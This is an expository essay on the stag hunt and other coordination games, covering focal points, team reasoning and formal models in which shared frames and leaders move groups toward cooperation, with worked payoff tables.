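# Framing, Shared Meaning and Leadership in Coordination Games

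## The stag hunt, frames and leaders: the problem and the claim

The stag hunt is a model of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Everyone does best if all cooperate, but a person who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives two examples. One is a bank run, since depositors are better off leaving their money in the bank if the others do the same. The other is the adoption of a technology that needs a minimum number of users.

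Some groups that face such a choice cooperate and others do not, even when the payoffs are the same. Some economists and sociologists attribute this to whether the members come to see the choice in the same way, and argue that a leader can shape this shared understanding.

### From Rousseau's hunters to a table of payoffs

The stag hunt takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which imagines early humans hunting deer together. Each hunter knew that the hunt depended on everyone staying at their post, yet any of them would run after a passing hare and care little that the others lost their deer. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) notes that this leaves open, among other things, what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everybody stays. He assumes that a hunter can catch a hare alone but never a deer, and that a share of the deer is worth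 much more than a hare. David Hume's two rowers are in the same position, because if only one pulls, the boat goes nowhere and the effort is lost.

In *The influence of labels in an experimental stag hunt game*, Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2019) used the payoffs below, in euros, to test whether a one-sentence label changes the choices of students in Montpellier. Two hunters choose at the same time. Each cell gives the row hunter's payoff, then the column hunter's.

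| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 10, 10 | 5, 9.25 |
| **Hunt hare** | 9.25, 5 | 8, 8 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Two stag hunters are in equilibrium, because one who switched to hare would drop from 10 to 9.25. Two hare hunters are in equilibrium too, because one who switched to stag would drop from 8 to 5. (In a third equilibrium each hunter picks at random, with fixed odds, but the slightest shift in those odds tips both hunters toward one of the other two.)

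Which option is better for a single hunter depends on how likely the other is to hunt stag. Call that probability *p*. The expected payoffs are:

- stag: 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p*
- hare: 9.25*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 1.25*p*

The two expected payoffs are equal when 3.75*p* = 3, which gives a break-even probability of *p* = 0.8. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter is more than 80 percent likely to cooperate. The threshold is high because one mistake loses much more than the other. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 5 instead of 8, a loss of 3, while one who chases a hare when the other went for the stag gets 9.25 instead of 10, a loss of 0.75. The first loss is four times the second, so the odds that the other hunter will cooperate must be better than four to one.

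The efficient, or payoff-dominant, equilibrium is the one that is best for every player, here both hunting stag. The safe, or risk-dominant, equilibrium is the one whose action is the better bet when a player is unsure what the others will do. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 7.5 from stag and 8.625 from hare, so hare is the safe choice. The efficient and safe equilibria differ in any two-player stag hunt with a break-even probability above one half.

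### Why it is not a prisoner's dilemma

People often confuse the stag hunt with the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a version of the dilemma in which two partners choose high or low effort. If both work hard they get 7 each, and if both slack they get 6 each. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other 5. A player gets one unit more by slacking whatever the partner does, so even someone who fully trusts the partner to work hard does better by slacking. Games in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do are called social dilemmas.

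In a stag hunt, a hunter who trusts the other enough has a selfish reason to cooperate. Anyone who can change what the hunters believe about each other can therefore change what they do, without changing their payoffs or motives. This makes the stag hunt well suited to a theory of framing.

### Why knowing the best outcome does not settle the choice

Two hunters, Anna and Ben, who see the table will agree that 10 each is the best result. That does not yet give Anna a reason to hunt stag, because she should do so only if she is at least 80 percent sure that Ben will too. She knows that Ben would like 10, but he will hunt stag only if he is equally sure of her, and his confidence depends on his guess about hers. This reasoning cannot settle which animal to hunt, because at every step it supports whichever one both hunters expect.

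Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, calls this predicament strategic uncertainty, because players know all the payoffs but not what the others will do. To choose the best option, a player must think its merits so obvious that the others will probably think them obvious to everybody. Theorists have also struggled to say which option players should choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built a general theory of equilibrium selection, gave priority to the efficient equilibrium in 1988. By 1995, Harsanyi had switched to the safe one, as Charness (2000) recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

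Coordination failure, in which a group settles on a worse equilibrium or on none, is common in the laboratory. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants and 18 sets of conditions. In two of the 18, nobody was hunting stag by the eighth round. People hunt stag more often where the break-even probability is lower, but much of the variation remains unexplained. Where the break-even probability lay between 0.5 and 0.9, the share of stag hunters in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Some of that spread probably reflects how often the same two people met. Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which each participant faced sixteen stag hunts at once. At middling levels of risk, these participants hunted stag less than those in the earlier experiments, who had played one game at a time. The researchers suggest that context matters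 as well as payoffs.

For a group of hare hunters to become stag hunters, each has to change her beliefs about the others. Skyrms observes that game theory built on rational choice does not explain how or why this might happen. Framing is one proposed explanation.

### Many hunters: the weak-link game

More hunters make the problem worse. The standard version for groups is the weak-link game, or minimum-effort game, which *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) made into the classic laboratory example. Each member of a group privately decides how hard to work. Everyone's payoff rises with the lowest effort anyone chose and falls with their own, so any effort above the group's minimum is wasted. *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005) compares the game to an assembly line that moves at the speed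 of its slowest worker. Any level of effort that all members share is an equilibrium, because working harder than the rest does not raise the minimum, and working less lowers it by more than the saved effort is worth. The highest shared level is the efficient equilibrium.

In the main version of the experiment, which Crawford summarises, players in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30 that round, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 in a group whose minimum was 1 earned $0.10. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the participants were choosing the lowest effort.

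The break-even probability shows why cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose the stag in the table escapes unless every member of a larger group hunts it. A stag hunter gets 10 if the stag is caught and 5 if not, while a hare hunter gets 9.25 if all the others hunt stag and 8 otherwise. The break-even probability is still 0.8, but it is now the probability that all the others hunt stag. If there are three others and they decide independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to hunt stag. If there are fifteen, each must be about 98.5 percent likely. Hume made a similar point when he argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot.

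### Frames, labels, talk and leaders

A frame is the description under which a player sees the situation and the options. Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien (2021), in *What Situation Is This?*, model a frame as a set of categories. People sort many different circumstances into a few kinds without noticing, then act sensibly given the kind they think they are in. A label is only a name or sentence that someone attaches to a game or an option without changing the payoffs. One of the labels in the Montpellier experiment is "Option X preserves the environment".

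A label can create a focal point, an option that stands out to all players, so that each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people would go if they had agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where. The most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station. A focal point helps people coordinate, but not necessarily on a good option. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues who want to eat together in a small town where the first eatery that comes to mind, at the railway station, is also the worst. Meeting there gives each a payoff of 1, while meeting at any of the three better eateries would give each 3.

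Whatever stands out has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hunter who hears in private that the others favour stag cannot tell whether they have heard the same about her. For this reason, Charness began an experiment on stag hunts by giving every participant a copy of the instructions and having the instructions read aloud to the room.

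Cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Researchers disagree about whether it can get both players in a stag hunt to hunt stag. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that it cannot in games like the one in the table. Even a hunter who intends to chase hares gets 9.25 if the other hunts stag and only 8 otherwise, so she gains by promising stag whatever she plans to do, and her promise carries no information. Farrell and Rabin accepted that this argument had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

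Charness tested this on students in Barcelona with three games of Aumann's type. One member of each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Both chose stag in 86 percent of the pairings, compared with 13 to 21 percent without messages, depending on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of slip, 79 percent of the messages promised cooperation but only 12 percent of the promisers kept their word, so the students were not choosing stag simply because they felt bound by what they had written. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), however, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found agreements fragile when players care which option the other takes. In their version, messages raised the share of stag choices only from 19 to 42 percent, although 81 percent of the messages announced stag.

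A leader is someone whose words or acts reach the whole group before it chooses. Brandts and Cooper write that a manager's task in a weak-link group is to change employees' beliefs about what other employees do. A leader in this sense needs no title and may not need a frame. Skyrms describes a model in which one central Huntsman hunts with each of the others in turn and seldom changes habits, while the others respond to whatever their partners did last. If everyone hunts hare and the Huntsman switches to stag, the others will probably be hunting stag two rounds later. If everyone hunts stag and the Huntsman switches to hare, the others switch to hare just as fast. Nobody in the model comes to see the hunt differently, so a leader's success is not by itself evidence for framing.

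### Four things called framing

Writers use "framing" for at least four different acts, and evidence for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Someone can give an option a name, as in the Montpellier experiment. The players see the same table, but one of its rows now has a good or bad association.

An experimenter can describe the options plainly but give the whole game a name, such as a partnership or a contest. The name may suggest how other people will behave or what behaviour is fitting.

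Someone can change whom the hunters count as "we". Two strangers each ask what to do given what the other will do, so the 80 percent threshold applies. Two members of one band may instead ask "what should we do?" and then each do their part, which theorists call team reasoning. The answer is to hunt stag, and neither hunter has to estimate the odds that the other will.

Someone can also change which game people think they are playing, which does more than rename the game because it changes the payoffs they see. Skyrms uses the example of Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who thinks it clever to break agreements. The Foole considers only a single round and sees a prisoner's dilemma. If there is a 60 percent chance of another round after each one, and the others cooperate until someone cheats them and never again afterwards, the payoffs over the whole series are different. Mutual cooperation gives each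 player 7.5 and mutual defection gives each 5, while a cheat among cooperators gets 7 and a cooperator facing a cheat gets 4. That is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Persuading the Foole to look ahead doesn't change the actual situation, but it lets him see that a selfish player might choose to cooperate. Gibbons and colleagues think that firms get stuck in a similar way. A team that performs badly may be playing the best equilibrium it can perceive, and when its members visit a better team, they cannot make sense of what they see.

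Showing people a sentence beside an option on a computer screen is very different from persuading a workforce that its quarrel with management is a joint venture.

### The claim in three strengths

The claim that framing produces cooperation comes in three strengths, and a reader can accept a weaker one while rejecting a stronger.

The weakest version of the claim is that frames affect which equilibrium a group reaches. An experimenter can establish it by holding the payoffs fixed, varying the description and finding that behaviour changes. A description that leads hunters to choose the hare supports this version just as much as one that leads them to choose the stag.

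A more demanding claim is that leaders can use frames to reach the efficient equilibrium. The leader's description has to point toward stag and prevail over what the group already expects, which after repeated failed hunts will be another failure. The change must also come from the description itself, not from followers copying the leader's example or responding to better pay.

The strongest version of the claim is that framing is the main route to the efficient equilibrium. Successful frames alone can't establish this, because framing has to be compared with other routes. Better incentives lower the break-even probability, smaller groups leave each member fewer people to rely on, and free choice of partners lets stag hunters find one another. The title of Brandts and Cooper's paper comes close to the strong version, and they found that what managers wrote to their employees raised profits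 more than higher bonuses did. But the messages that worked best asked outright for high effort and pointed out that everyone would gain from it. It is debatable whether this is framing or just cheap talk from someone the whole group can hear, and how far the result supports the strong version depends on the answer.

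## Focal points and team reasoning: how a shared description could select an equilibrium

Theorists have proposed two main ways a new description could change what a group does while the payoffs stay the same. It could create a focal point by making one option stand out, so that each player chooses it because she expects the others to. Or it could prompt team reasoning, in which players see the decision as the group's rather than their own. Focal points help to explain how two strangers can meet in a large city, but they apply poorly to a stag hunt. Team reasoning suits the stag hunt better, though its theorists have had trouble explaining what leads people to reason this way.

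### Options that stand out

Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) begins with a man who gets separated from his wife in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Like two stag hunters, each has to guess what the other expects, so they need a place obvious enough that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

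Schelling tried puzzles of this sort on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When players had to name the same side of a coin, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to tick the same square in a four-by-four grid, 24 of 41 ticked the top left corner, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Nearly everyone who had to guess the hour of the New York meeting chose noon.

To be a focal point, an option has to be unique as well as conspicuous. Schelling gave some respondents a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house would all have met, but the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

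People will even follow a focal point that pays them less than the alternative. In one puzzle, two players won money only if they named the same side of a coin. Heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 As and 15 Bs chose heads. The Bs would have earned more by matching on tails, but they had no way to arrange it.

Schelling also found that a detail in the wording could move the focal point. In one puzzle, two people had to split a $25 tax without talking, and each would have to pay the full $25 if their offers totaled less than that. Schelling mentioned that one earned $100 a year and the other $150. Twelve of the 16 respondents offered a share proportional to their income, $10 or $15. In a similar puzzle about dividing $100, with no incomes mentioned, 36 of 40 asked for half. When Schelling listed the incomes among other facts,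 such as family size and spending habits, most respondents chose an equal split.

Schelling's lesson for negotiators was that much of the skill in bargaining may lie in how somebody poses the problem before the talks begin. A committee dividing a cost, for example, has already lost some of its freedom if its instructions call the shares "dues" rather than "taxes", because each word brings different precedents to mind.

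### Precedent and convention

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used Schelling's puzzles to explain how people keep to the same side of the road or speak the same language without having agreed to. Roughly, a convention is a regularity in behavior in a recurring situation that everyone follows, expects everyone else to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. A convention can start by agreement, by luck, or because one option happened to be conspicuous. Precedent then keeps it going, since having worked last time makes an option stand out.

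Following a precedent depends on how people describe it. Suppose Anna phones Ben, the line fails and Anna calls back. The next day Ben phones Anna and the line fails again. Anna should call back if yesterday's rule was "Anna calls back", but Ben should if it was "whoever phoned first calls back". Yesterday's events fit both rules, and Lewis notes that they fit countless others. Precedents help only because people mostly notice the same analogies.

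A precedent can help people coordinate even if it never happened. Lewis imagines one friend telling another a story about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If the two friends are then separated in the same way, both may go to Charles Street, whether or not either believed the story. This suggests that a leader could coordinate a group with no history of its own by giving everyone the same story to act on.

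Lewis applied his account to Rousseau's hunters. If they always stay with the hunt, they do so by convention, because each trusts the others to stay as before. If they always split up to catch rabbits, that is also a convention. So shared expectations can keep a group at the worse equilibrium as firmly as at the better one.

### What each player notices

Schelling thought that finding a focal point took imagination more than logic. The economist Michael Bacharach tried to make it part of the logic with his variable frame theory, which starts from the idea that a player can choose only what she has some way of singling out. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) gives the example of a red cube and three balls, one blue, one yellow and one red. Someone who notices only shapes has no way to choose the yellow ball. She can take the cube, one of the balls at random, or any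 of the four objects at random. Someone who also notices colours has more options. As *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) puts it, people play a game rationally, but which game they play depends on what they happen to perceive.

Suppose two players each choose one of five bottles and win a prize if they choose the same one. Four bottles have the same shape and the fifth has a different shape. Each player notices the difference with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't notice picks at random. If those who notice take the odd bottle, a player who takes it has a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance of matching, because the other player either notices too or picks at random and lands on that bottle one time in five. Picking at random would give her a 0.2 chance.

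Her best choice still depends on what the other noticers do:

| Her choice | Chance of matching if other noticers take the odd bottle | Chance of matching if other noticers pick one of the four alike |
|---|---|---|
| The odd bottle | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| One of the four alike | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Any bottle at random | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The players could therefore settle on avoiding the odd bottle. This would be a poor arrangement, but no player who noticed the odd bottle would gain by being the only one to choose it. Bacharach ruled this out by adding the principle that rational players discard an equilibrium when another is better for everyone.

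This principle does little harm in the bottle game. In a stag hunt, however, the principle itself is in dispute, and taking for granted that the hunters will follow it and go for the stag assumes away their problem. Bacharach and Stahl acknowledged that in experiments with mixed motives, players often settle on the safe equilibrium instead of the efficient one, and that nobody had yet offered a compelling argument for the principle.

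### Does standing out give anyone a reason?

In *Rationality and Salience*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1989) argued that a rational player has no reason to choose an option just because it stands out. In her example, a kidnapper has locked two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with a board of four coloured buttons. They go free if both press the same colour, and die otherwise. Before they choose, both hear a radio report that the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food at the president's birthday party will be red. Red now stands out to both of them, and both know this.

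Gilbert asked what Sally can work out if she knows only that Joe is rational, that he wants to live and that red stands out for him too. She should press red if Joe will. Reasoning from his side, she finds that he should press red if she will. Repeating this reasoning never removes the condition, so she still doesn't know what Joe will do, even though the radio drew her attention to red.

Gilbert added a variation in which the radio instead announces that Sally and Joe are both phobic about red and would avoid it at any cost. Red now stands out even more than before, but it is the one colour that neither should press. Something similar could happen to a group whose hunts have always failed. The stag may be the most conspicuous option because everyone knows that nobody hunts it.

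Gilbert considered two replies, from the philosophers Jane Heal and David Gauthier. Heal argued that the players have reason enough to choose the salient option because doing so is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert answered that they would coordinate just as well if both pressed blue, so this gives a player reason to press red only if she already expects the other to press it. Gauthier suggested that the players should see the situation as a choice between two options, "take the salient one" and "pick at random", which makes the answer obvious. But Sally gains by seeing it that way only if Joe does too, and she has no more reason to expect this than to expect him to press red.

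Variable frame theory answers part of this objection, since on Bacharach's account players don't decide how they see the bottles. A player who notices the shapes automatically has the options of taking the odd bottle or picking one of the four that are alike. But she still needs a reason to expect others who notice the shapes to take the odd bottle.

The most convincing reply is to give up the claim that reason alone leads people to the salient option. Lewis had suggested that people may pick the salient option as a last resort, or may merely expect one another to do so. Gilbert similarly thought that people probably feel an unreasoned pull towards whatever stands out, and that each person sees no reason to resist it, knowing that the others feel it too.

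Bacharach and Stahl formally modelled this kind of pull. The simplest players, at "level 0", choose at random among the options as they perceive them. One who notices the odd bottle perceives two options, "the odd one" and "one of the others", so she takes the odd bottle half the time. If the probability of noticing is 0.6, a level-0 player takes the odd bottle with probability 0.38 and each of the others with probability about 0.16. A level-1 player, who notices the shapes and expects to meet a level-0 player, should therefore take the odd bottle, and so should players who think further ahead.

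More steps of reasoning may even do harm. Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, attacked Lewis's view as developed by later philosophers, including Cubitt and Sugden in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). Two friends who want to have lunch together have always gone to McDonald's. One of them can predict from this that the other will go there again. But if she believes that he is making the same prediction about her, she predicts his choice from his expectation, and their history is no longer a reason. Schönherr concluded that a person may rely on precedent only while she suspends judgement about how the other is reasoning, which implies that common knowledge does not simply strengthen a focal point.

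### From matching to hunting

Schelling's puzzles and the bottle game are hard because the players don't know which option to choose. Stag hunters already agree on the best result but lack confidence in one another, and making the stag more conspicuous does not automatically create that confidence.

In the bottle game, players can coordinate on the odd bottle even if it attracts them only slightly. Suppose one player in twenty takes the odd bottle on impulse and the rest choose at random. The odd bottle is then slightly more likely to be chosen than any other, so it is the best choice for anyone who thinks about it. Each player who takes it for this reason makes it an even better choice for the others.

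With the payoffs in the Montpellier table, a weak pull toward the stag is not enough to make a hunter who thinks about her choice hunt it. If 30 percent of hunters go for the stag on impulse and the rest hunt hare, she expects 6.5 from the stag and 8.375 from the hare, so she hunts hare. The stag would be her better choice only if the impulse moved more than 80 percent of hunters. If Bacharach and Stahl's level-0 players chose between the two animals at random, a level-1 player would hunt hare, and so would a level-2 player, who expects to meet a level-0 or level-1 player.

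The safe option also removes the need to match the other player. Schelling's B players accepted $2 because the alternative was nothing, whereas a hare hunter gets at least 8 whatever the other hunter does. Attention can also settle on the wrong payoff, because the 5 stands out as the lowest in the table just as the 10 stands out as the highest. The 5 goes to the hunter who wrongly trusted the other.

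Lewis saw that agreeing on the best outcome might not be enough to reach it. He imagined a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but who will keep whatever he receives if even one doesn't. Although all thousand can see the best outcome, Lewis thought it practically certain that the millionaire would never have to pay. Lewis himself would have kept his $10.

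Lewis's definitions exclude the Montpellier version of the game. He required a coordination problem to have at least two equilibria in which nobody would be better off if any one person, including somebody else, had acted differently. His rabbit catchers meet this condition because they eat the same whatever the others do. A Montpellier hare hunter, however, earns more if the other player hunts stag, so when both hunt hare, each would be better off if the other switched. This is why Aumann doubted promises, and the problem does not arise in Schelling's coin and grid puzzles, where nobody gains by misleading anybody.

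Harsanyi's two positions fit two ways of seeing the game. He and Selten first gave priority to the efficient equilibrium, which makes more sense if each player asks which outcome would be best for both and trusts the other to do the same. His later preference for the safe equilibrium is natural for a player who treats the other's choice as an uncertain event.

A frame can therefore help stag hunters in two ways. It can make each more than 80 percent sure that the other will hunt, for example by reminding both of a hunt that succeeded, or it can get them to ask a different question.

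### Asking "what should we do?"

The main theorists of team reasoning are Bacharach, the economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold. They began with games simpler than the stag hunt, such as Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose Hi or Lo. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Hardly anyone would hesitate to choose Hi, yet standard theory offers no reason for it, because each player does best by matching the other's choice, whichever it is. Gold and Colman (2018) argue that team reasoning, unlike standard game theory, can explain why players select the outcome that is best for all of them.

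A team reasoner begins by looking at the combinations of actions open to the pair, not by predicting the other player. She finds the combination that is best for the pair and does her part in it. Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), wrote this out as explicit rules of inference, with premises about the situation and what the agents want, and a conclusion about what to do. They wanted to answer the suspicions that team reasoning is only individual reasoning with special preferences, or that it isn't reasoning at all.

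The stag hunt is easy if both hunters are sure that both are team reasoners, but hard if some people reason as a team and others don't. Bacharach studied the hard case, which Pacuit and Roy (2010) list as "unreliable team interaction" in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*.

Suppose each hunter reasons as a team member with probability *w*, independently of the other, and otherwise hunts hare. The team members need a common rule. If their rule is to hunt hare, the pair always earns 16. If it is to hunt stag, there are three possibilities:

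| Who reasons as a team member | Probability | Pair's total | Difference from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *w*² | 20 | +4 |
| Only one | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | 14.25 | −1.75 |
| Neither | (1 − *w*)² | 16 | 0 |

The average gain from the stag rule is 4*w*² − 3.5*w*(1 − *w*) = 7.5*w*² − 3.5*w*, which is positive when *w* is above about 0.47.

This threshold of 0.47 is far below the individual hunter's 0.8 because a team chooses a rule for all its members. An individual hunter takes the other's behaviour as given and asks whether she would gain by going for the stag herself. When a team changes its rule, everyone who reasons as a member changes at once, so the team compares two ways for the pair to behave, and the other hunter's choice is no longer fixed.

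Between the two thresholds, the rule benefits the pair, but a team member who considered only her own payoff would switch to hunting hare. At *w* = 0.6, the rule raises the pair's average total from 16 to 16.6. A team member who hunts stag averages 8, the same as she would earn if everyone hunted hare, while a hunter who stays with the hare averages 8.75. The entire gain goes to the people who didn't join the team.

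Below 0.47, even a loyal team should keep choosing hare, so the theory does not support the idea that a few committed cooperators should always go first.

The same example shows why team reasoning is more than concern for the other person. A hunter could care about the pair's total but still ask what she should do given what the other will do. If the other hunts hare, she should hunt hare too, because going for the stag alone would cut the total from 16 to 14.25. If the other hunts stag, she should hunt stag. Caring about the total lowers her break-even probability from 0.8 to about 0.23, but she still faces two equilibria and has to guess which one the other expects. When *w* is 0.3, she would hunt stag with a partner who did so three times in ten, whereas the team would do better if everyone hunted hare.

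### What puts a person in the "we" frame

The usefulness of team reasoning thus depends on how many people do it, and its theorists disagree about what leads people to do it. Bacharach thought that people begin to reason as a team when they see themselves as members of one. He treated seeing oneself this way as a frame like any other, and drew on findings in social psychology that people can identify with a group because they share a nationality or merely a birthday, have survived the same accident, hear somebody speak of "we", or face a rival group.

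Features of a game can do the same. Bacharach pointed to two of them, that the players share an interest in one outcome over another and that neither can bring about the better one alone. Stag hunts have both features, so the "we" frame should come fairly easily to people who notice them. A prisoner's dilemma also has both, but he thought players could see it in two ways, depending on whether they attend to the outcomes they would share or to the chance of being double-crossed. The Montpellier table can be read in the same two ways. A hunter who compares 10 each with 8 each sees a joint project, while one who notices the lone hunter's 5 sees a risk. Salience matters here after all, but it selects a way of thinking about the game, and only indirectly which animal to hunt.

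Bacharach compared such a switch to seeing the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and he denied that people choose which one they see. The comparison may exaggerate how little control they have, since somebody who knows the drawing can look for the duck. But he had a good reason for not treating the frame as a rational choice. Suppose a hunter is deciding whether to ask "what should we do?" or "what should I do?", and knows that the first question will lead her to the stag and the second to the hare. Choosing between the questions then has the same payoffs as choosing between the animals, so she should ask the "we" question only if she is more than 80 percent sure that the other hunter will ask it too. Gilbert had made this objection to Gauthier. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela, whose view Petersson discusses, assumed that people can switch between the two perspectives by rational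 choice.

On Sugden's account, a member has reason to do her part only if she has some assurance that the others are also reasoning as a team. Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, asked what could justify that assurance. It can't rest on an ordinary prediction, because team reasoning was supposed to spare the players from having to predict one another. Roth concluded that if team reasoning is really different from individual reasoning, a team reasoner's belief that the others are team reasoners must be rational without resting on evidence, which is strange for a belief about other people.

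Bacharach's probability *w* partly solves this problem, because a hunter can learn from experience how often people around her think as a team. But she also learns how often they hunt stag, and if they do so six times in ten, she learns that hunting hare has the higher expected payoff. She will keep following the team's rule only as long as she doesn't ask what she should do as an individual.

Evidence that nearly everyone has adopted the frame would remove the conflict, since above 0.8 both questions have the same answer. A hunter can't get that evidence by thinking harder about the table, so it has to come from something that reaches all the hunters and that each knows has reached the others, such as a common danger or a speaker everyone can hear.

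## Formal models of shared frames and of leaders who change them

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), David Kreps argued that a firm's culture works much like a focal point. As Itoh (2016) recounts in *A Retrospective*, Kreps started from the fact that employment contracts cannot cover everything, so the employer usually decides what to do when something unforeseen comes up. The employee accepts this as long as she trusts the employer to be fair, and the employer has reason to be fair to keep a valuable reputation. But reputation works only if both sides can tell whether a decision was fair, even in situations neither foresaw. Kreps thought firms handle this with principles that everyone knows and can apply to new cases. On his account, a firm's culture is partly these principles and partly the way its members pass them on.

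People who expect to keep dealing with one another can sustain many patterns of behaviour, some much better for them than others. Kreps suggested that different corporate cultures might be different equilibria of the same repeated game, which would explain why similar plants perform differently. Gibbons and colleagues found this suggestive but incomplete. Members of the worse plant in such a model know that a better equilibrium exists, but the model includes no way for them to try for it and no reason why reaching it should be hard. In a stag hunt, the reason could be that each member doubts the others. Gibbons and colleagues proposed instead that members cannot see the better equilibrium from within their frame.

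### A world of mixed games

Schelling remarked that we have good names for players whose interests coincide, such as "partners", and for those whose interests clash, such as "opponents", but none for players in between. Gibbons and colleagues built their model around the games these players face, treating each as a mix of pure common interest and pure conflict.

Gibbons and colleagues gave a numerical example in the 2017 working paper that preceded the published article. In the common-interest game, two players get 10 each if both cooperate, 6 each if only one does, and 2 each if neither does. In the conflict game, a player who defects against a cooperator takes 6 from the cooperator, and otherwise both get 0. If the two games are equally likely, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, because they expect 5 each from joint cooperation and 1 each from joint defection, while a lone defector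 expects 6 and a lone cooperator 0. If the common-interest game is more than 60 percent likely, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

In the published version, two numbers between 0 and 1 describe every game. The reward, *r*, is what cooperation yields in the common-interest part, and 1 − *r* is what a defector takes in the conflict part. The prominence, *p*, is the weight of the common-interest part. One player's payoffs are then:

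| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | *pr* | −(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) |
| **Defect** | (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) | −*pr* |

Cooperating is better, whatever the other player does, if *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *r* + *p* > 1. If the sum is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *r* and *p* are drawn independently, with all values equally likely, so half of the games are of each kind.

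### Four situations and two rules

Players who saw *r* and *p* exactly would cooperate in half of the games and defect in the other half. But Gibbons and colleagues assume that people can judge the reward only as high or low, depending on whether it lies above a threshold, and the prominence in the same way. These two thresholds are the frame. They sort all possible games into four situations, and players treat each game as if it were the average game in its situation. They attribute any difference from what they expected to noise.

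If both features are high, the players always cooperate, and if both are low, they always defect. When one is high and the other low, their choice depends on the frame. Suppose both thresholds are 0.49. A low feature then averages 0.245 and a high one 0.745. These add up to 0.99, which is less than 1, so the typical mixed game looks like a prisoner's dilemma. If both thresholds are 0.51, the averages are 0.255 and 0.755, which add up to 1.01, so the typical mixed game looks like a common-interest game.

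| What the players see | Share of games (threshold 0.49) | Choice | Share of games (threshold 0.51) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features high | 26% | Cooperate | 24% | Cooperate |
| One high, one low | 50% | Defect | 50% | Cooperate |
| Both low | 24% | Defect | 26% | Defect |

Gibbons and colleagues call the two rules "defection by default" and "cooperation by default". In general, players cooperate by default if the two thresholds add up to more than 1. People classify very few games differently after the shift from 0.49 to 0.51, but the share of games in which they cooperate rises from 26 to 74 percent.

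Although fewer games count as good under a higher threshold, the average mixed game is better because people who are hard to impress use the word "low" for some fairly good games.

Suppose the team with the threshold of 0.49 visits the team with 0.51. In 48 percent of games, both teams see one high feature and one low one. The visitors expect everyone to defect, but the hosts cooperate. If asked why, the hosts describe the situation just as the visitors would and draw the opposite conclusion. In about one game in 2,500 the puzzle is reversed, because the visitors see two high features where the hosts see two low ones. The visitors need not suspect from any of this that the two teams classify situations differently, and Gibbons and colleagues think this is why competitors find a good culture so hard to copy.

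### Why a coarse frame can beat full information

To compare frames, Gibbons and colleagues assume that both thresholds have the same value, *x*, and use a formula for how well the players do on average. On its scale, players who always cooperated would score 1 and players who always defected would score −1. Players who saw every game exactly would score 0.67. The score for players with a frame is:

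- 1 − 2*x*⁴ if *x* is above one half
- 1 − 4*x*² + 2*x*⁴ if *x* is below one half

| Threshold | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Defection by default | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | Defection by default | 0.41 |
| 0.49 | Defection by default | 0.15 |
| 0.51 | Cooperation by default | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | Cooperation by default | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | Cooperation by default | 0.52 |

Players with a threshold between 0.5 and about 0.64, or below about 0.30, do better than players with full information.

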